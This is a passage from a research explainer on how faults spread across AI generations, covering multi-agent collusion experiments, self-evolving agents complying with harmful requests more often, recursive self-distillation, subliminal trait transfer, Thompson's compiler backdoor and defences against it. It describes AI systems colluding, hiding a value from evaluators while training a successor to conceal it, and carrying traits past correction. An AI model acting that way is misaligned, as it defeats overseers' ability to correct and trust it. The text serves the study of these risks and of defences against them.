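The trained versions started out more accurate than the untrained one and ended slightly less accurate. Accuracy fluctuated between rounds, so the small differences at the end mean little, but tool use clearly fell. The agents had also learned something true about easy problems and applied it to problems where it didn't hold, which is closer to a bad habit than to a new goal.

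Han and colleagues also studied how a forbidden strategy spreads by imitation. In each of three rounds, eight agents decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20% and the other agents' capital stayed the same. Colluding was therefore profitable on average only if it was more likely than not to succeed. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and earned.

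When collusion required four agents, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO. The rates later rose when collusion required only two or four agents. In one game between GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When collusion required six or eight agents, early attempts failed and the rates fell, often almost to zero.

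Raising the threshold from four colluders to six makes collusion much less likely to succeed. If eight agents each collude independently with probability 35.7%, at least four collude in about 31% of games, but at least six do in under 3%. Agents have a reason to start colluding if it succeeds early and to stop if it fails.

The effect of training against a behaviour did last in another of the team's experiments, where groups of agents bargained over a number. Agents trained with DPO to push the number in their assigned direction rarely broke that rule over six rounds, while the untrained model broke it more and more often.

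### A safety loss with a control

Longer prompts can change a model's behaviour whatever they contain, so a fair test of stored experience has to control for prompt length. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that saved lessons from harmless tasks and retrieved up to three of them for each new task. The underlying models never changed. The control condition replaced the lessons with additional instructions of the same length.

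The table shows how often web-browsing agents carried out harmful requests on a benchmark called BrowserART, in per cent.

| Model | No stored lessons | Stored lessons | Equally long instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Agents in simulated households showed the same pattern. Averaged over the five models, the rate rose from 23% to 30% with stored lessons but stayed at 23% in the control condition. The content of the lessons therefore caused nearly all of the increase. The lessons described how to finish tasks but not when to refuse.

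Part of the increase reflects greater competence, though. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where the lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the lessons fixed the agent's output format. Those agents may already have been disposed to do harm but unable to carry it out.

The harmful rate rose quickly and then levelled off, although safety continued to decline in some runs of more than 800 steps. Storing examples of refusals largely prevented the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

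### Could rare misalignment compound?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raised the possibility that the rare misalignment in current models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lost control. It also described another possible future, in which the models are aligned and capable enough to solve alignment problems that people haven't solved.

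Selection could quickly make a rare fault common. If a judge keeps two answers out of six, a fault's frequency can at most triple each round. A fault in one answer in 1,000 could therefore reach about one in 12 after four rounds. If faulty answers are only twice as likely as others to survive selection, the fault reaches half of all answers after ten rounds. If they are half as likely to survive, it falls to about one in a million after ten rounds.

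In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed a rare fault becoming common in a coding agent that summarised strategies from its own work over three rounds. Its success rate on harmful coding requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The first test had no stored strategies in the prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the strategies' content and how much from the longer prompt.

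*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of growth over successive versions. In self-distillation, a model learns to answer as it would have answered with an extra cue in its prompt. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round. The researchers used the word "Excellent" as the cue, along with 20 harmful requests that the models all refused or answered safely at first.

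On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, Qwen3-14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97% and that of another model, Phi-4, from 26% to 94%. These figures are peaks, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the training stage with the highest harmful scores. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not produce the effect, and with the control cue "Do not help with my request", harmful behaviour decreased or stayed about the same. No judge was choosing among answers, so the rise in compliance came from transmission. The training began with safe answers, so a filter that checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

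These results support the claim that a fault can spread through later versions, even when the training material looks harmless. They don't test the rest of Anthropic's scenario, because no model designed its successor, researchers chose the training procedures, and no one measured whether people understood the faults less well as the faults spread.

In other experiments, traits mostly persisted or faded instead of growing. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and misanthropy. They then trained each generation on its predecessor's output, starting again from the original model each time. In one group of 270 runs, only 12 amplified a trait, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth cycle or later.

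This fits the Price equation. Without a judge, the selection term is zero, so nothing consistently favours the trait. The few cases of growth were also fragile. Superstitious optimism increased in a run that began with 24 examples but nearly vanished in one that began with 26. When a trait grew, the answers usually became less coherent, and one model ended up producing little except lucky emojis. A judge that also required sensible answers would reject many of these answers.

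The trait grew reliably when Roe and colleagues carried each generation's weights into the next and trained the model to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. The latest answers showed more of the trait, so each cycle selected for it. Restarting each generation from the original weights mostly prevented the growth, much as Drexler's checkpoints would.

A fault can also be too rare for selection to act on. If a loop generates 500 answers in a round and the fault appears in one in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the answers shows it. The judge then has no faulty answer to keep or reject, but the model might still produce one later. Some traits can also be passed on through data that shows no sign of them.

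## Can a fault survive after its cause is removed?

Replacing the bakery's misleading log would not change the setting the program adopted because of it, though an engineer could see $s = 1$ in the code. Other faults remain after their cause is removed, but in places where few people look. The classic example is a fault in a compiler, the program that translates source code written by people into the binary code a computer runs.

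### Thompson's compiler

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version of the compiler builds the next. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that malicious code in a compiler can therefore copy itself into later versions, even after it has been removed from the source code.

He began with a harmless case. Programmers wanted the C compiler to accept `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, character code 11. The new source code couldn't define `\v` by using `\v`, because the existing compiler didn't recognize the symbol. So a programmer wrote the number 11 into the source, compiled it once and installed the result. After that, the source could define `\v` as `\v`. The number 11 no longer appeared in it, but every later compiler still translated `\v` to 11 because the compiler that built it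 did.

Thompson used the same trick to hide a fault. He changed the compiler so that it did two extra things:

- When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user.
- When it compiled a compiler, it added both of these changes to the new one.

He could then compile the altered source once, install the binary and restore the original source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the faulty compiler would produce another faulty compiler, so $a$ is 1 in the linear recursion for errors.

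*Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes that draws on online discussions, reports that Thompson actually did this inside his organisation, but a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed the growth and rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, which removed the fault without their knowing it was there. This account is second-hand, but it shows how a copying error can expose a fault that perfect copying would have kept hidden.

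Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't write themselves, however carefully they read the source. But the fault is still in the binary, and someone who examines the binary may find it. Thompson expected faults to be harder to find at lower levels of a computer, and thought a well-hidden one in a processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect.

### Does the same argument apply to AI?

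A forum post titled *Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?* applies the argument to an AI system that designs its own successor. In its example, an evaluator asks the system which futures it values, gets a terrible answer and tells the system to change that value in the next version. The system could make the change, or it could train its successor to give a better answer while keeping the old value, and to pass on both the value and the concealment. The post concludes that people could never fully trust a correction after such an answer, even if they checked every input to the training.

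Thompson argued that reading source code is not enough, but the post also rules out testing the finished system. The post's example needs a system with the goal of deceiving its evaluator and enough understanding of training to control what its successor learns. Thompson's compiler needed neither, since it only had to recognise two pieces of text. But a fault that depends on recognising particular text may disappear when a later version changes that text, and a self-improving system may rewrite itself often.

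One commenter, who works on autonomous machines, replied that most improvements would change the neural networks but not the software that runs them. A fault in that software could stay hidden for years, but engineers could find it by analysing the binary code. The commenter also suggested building the system from separate modules and preventing the higher ones from changing the lower ones. Another reader expected an AI to rebuild itself from scratch to avoid inherited faults. That assumes the AI would look for them, but in the post's example the system itself hides the fault.

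### Comparing independent builds

David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling, which he described in full in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Suppose engineers have a compiler's source code and a binary, $A$, that its suppliers say they made by compiling this source with an earlier copy of the same compiler. The engineers also need an independent compiler, $B$. They then take three steps:

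1. They compile the source with $B$ to get a new compiler, $C_1$. Its binary code will differ from $A$'s, because $B$ translates in its own way, but it should do what the source says.
2. They compile the source again, this time with $C_1$, to get $C_2$.
3. They compare $C_2$ with $A$, bit by bit.

If $A$ matches its source, then $A$ and $C_1$ are two translations of the same source, so they should produce identical output from the same input. $C_2$ should therefore match $A$ exactly. If $A$ contains Thompson's fault and $B$ doesn't, $C_2$ will lack the fault and differ from $A$.

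$B$ can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it translates this source correctly and doesn't share $A$'s hidden fault. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a date stored in the binary. A match means that the binary corresponds to its source, but any fault written openly in the source will be in both binaries. Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

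The method requires a single correct output. Neural network training doesn't have one, because two uncompromised runs on the same data can produce different weights if they start from different random numbers. Engineers could train an independent model on the same data and compare how the two models behave, but the comparison would cover only the situations they thought to test.

### Starting from 357 bytes

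The other defence is to avoid inherited binaries as far as possible and rebuild everything from a program small enough for a person to check. In 2023, the free-software project GNU Guix announced that it could trace more than 22,000 software packages back to a program of 357 bytes.

The program hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte that each pair stands for. Someone who knows the processor's instructions can check all 714 digits of hex0 itself by hand. Engineers use hex0 to build a slightly more convenient translator, which they use to build an assembler, then a simple C compiler, then better compilers up to GCC. People can read the source code for every step.

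Engineers chose this small start so that they could trust the result, and it works. A hidden fault in an old compiler can't reach the new one if the old compiler takes no part in building it. A 357-byte program also leaves little room for code that could recognise a compiler and tamper with it.

However, the small seed doesn't make the later source code safe. GCC has millions of lines, and a fault written there would be in the finished compiler no matter how trustworthy hex0 was. Besides the 357-byte seed, the build that Guix announced needed an existing operating-system kernel, a ready-made interpreter to direct the work, and a processor that nobody had rebuilt.

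The hex0 seed also doesn't learn anything. People wrote each program in the chain, so almost all the information in the final system came from outside the seed. The chain is good evidence that a small start can make software easier to trust, but it provides no evidence about how small a learner can be. A learning system that copied the method would need a source of lessons in place of the human programmers, and its engineers would need to trust those lessons too.

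### A trait hidden in numbers

Training data can carry a fault that nobody can see in it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it generate unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often acquired the trait. The effect also occurred when the data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

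van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment. Each teacher produced 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and the researchers trained students on 10,000 that passed a format check. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from the same model without the trait.

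One additional test used a teacher based on Qwen2.5-7B that had been told to favour a particular politician. The teacher's student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Other traits passed on weakly or not at all. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. The Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait.

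The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers' numbers from the controls'. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one only about 53% of the time. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports better results with a more elaborate method, which could approximately recover the teacher's instruction from the numbers alone, even in cases where students didn't acquire the trait. A filter may therefore miss a signal in the data, and a signal may be present without affecting the student.

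### The gradient argument

A program with two adjustable numbers, $u$ and $v$, shows how a fault can survive after its cause is removed. The program forecasts sales as $100u$ and also outputs $u + v$, which nobody uses. Both $u$ and $v$ start at 1, so the forecast is 100 and the unused output is 2. Training the teacher on real sales raises $u$ to 1.4, which raises its forecast to 140 and its unused output to 2.4.

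The student starts with the same settings but is trained only to match the unused number. Gradient descent changes $u$ and $v$ equally, since they affect the sum equally, and stops when both are 1.2. The student's forecast is now 120, so it has moved halfway to the teacher's forecast without training on any sales figures.

Suppose another student starts with $u = 0.9$ and $v = 1.8$. Its unused number is 2.7, which is too high, so training lowers both settings by 0.15. Its forecast falls from 90 to 75, further from the teacher's 140. Matching the unused number moved the forecast closer to the teacher's only for the student that shared the teacher's starting point.

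The general argument has the same form. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output the student will copy. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. To see whether that change goes in the teacher's direction, multiply the two:

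$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the training data is about. If the two started from different weights, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects the difference in starting weights, and closing that gap doesn't necessarily give the student the teacher's trait.

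*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) summarises the earlier proof as showing that transfer is guaranteed if the models share a starting point and the teacher's learning rate is small enough. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a version for a network with unused outputs. They find that having few such outputs limits what can be transferred, and that random noise is a better training input than real images because it affects more of the network.

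The basic argument covers only one small training step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether it still holds over many steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three that meant nothing. They trained a teacher on the ten digit outputs, then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

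Over 100 runs, the students read an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, although none had trained on one. Guessing would score about 10%. The step that improved copying also improved digit reading 78% of the time, though the directions for the two tasks were almost at right angles. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part of each step, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the students copied the meaningless outputs as well as before.

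This is strong evidence for the gradient argument in a small network. The method is less useful as a remedy, because the researchers had to know which trait to block and measure it at every step. Another method, which kept the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49.0%.

### Does the student need the same starting model?

A student model can pick up a skill from its teacher's answers to general instructions, but usually not if the two come from different model families. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered general instructions, and a student trained on those answers improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points over the base model. A control student, trained on answers from the unimproved model, stayed at the original level. When the student came from a different model family, it scored 9.5%,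 compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised that model's score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared start helps but is not necessary. They used small models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their original training data, or both. For their models with 160 million parameters, the table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median gain among those students.

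| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians leave out students that didn't beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain. The contrast was smaller in another group of models, with medians of 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models that shared neither initial weights nor training data. Using an independent model therefore helps prevent inherited traits, but doesn't always do so.

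Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights while the original model stays fixed. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those in its training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

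Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. But the sensitivity to instructions is a problem for anyone testing a successor, because a trait that doesn't appear in the test may still appear in use.

Engineers might also miss a related fault if they test a model's descendants only for the original one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own.

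For a self-modifying lineage, this means that Drexler's checkpoint and restart works only if the restarted copy doesn't learn from material the faulty system wrote. The two systems start from the same weights, so training on that material would come close to the conditions in which the trait passed on most reliably.

### An agent that kept a habit

Faults can also move between parts of a single agent. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later training in how to behave, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights. An edited self-description can change what the agent chooses to remember, and those memories may influence its actions or become training data. Restoring the original description then corrects only that layer, and the longer engineers wait to do so, the more of the agent has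 adapted to the edit.

Tallam tested this with a GPT-4.1-mini agent. The agent's original description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be decisive and give few caveats. While the edited version was active, users sent five messages asking for quick, confident advice, and the agent decided what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

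Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the agent's decisiveness on five workplace problems, using a scale from 1 to 7.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that survived the restoration was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary. It used five hand-written problems and one model family, and the paper gives no uncertainty range for the 0.68. The agent's weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't cover the deepest layer.

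Tallam's experiment also lacks a control agent that received the same stored messages but always had the original description. Those messages asked directly for speed and few caveats, so they might have made such an agent just as decisive. In that case, the edit itself had no lasting effect, and the agent was following its users' wishes.

### What a rollback has to restore

In each of these cases, people can correct the place where a fault began and leave the part that now carries it.

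| Case | What people might correct | What can still carry the fault | What a rollback must replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | The source code | The compiler's binary | The binary, using an independent compiler or a checked seed |
| Subliminal learning | Visible references to the trait | The remaining data and the student's weights | Both the data and the weights |
| Tallam's agent | The self-description | The memories | The memories and anything trained on them |

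Tallam's agent is the easiest to repair. Erasing its memories would return it to the first condition in the experiment, but would also remove anything useful it had learned. If the agent recorded which description was active when it stored each memory, engineers could delete only the suspect ones. Once a system has trained on its memories, engineers also need to restore weights saved before that training.

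The engineers also need to know when the fault entered. Suppose they save a copy every week and keep the latest ten. If a fault enters just before the first copy and they notice it after the fifteenth, every copy they have contains it. Silent bugs can easily go unnoticed that long. The engineers would then have to rebuild from the original seed, if they kept it, using lessons that no faulty generation produced.
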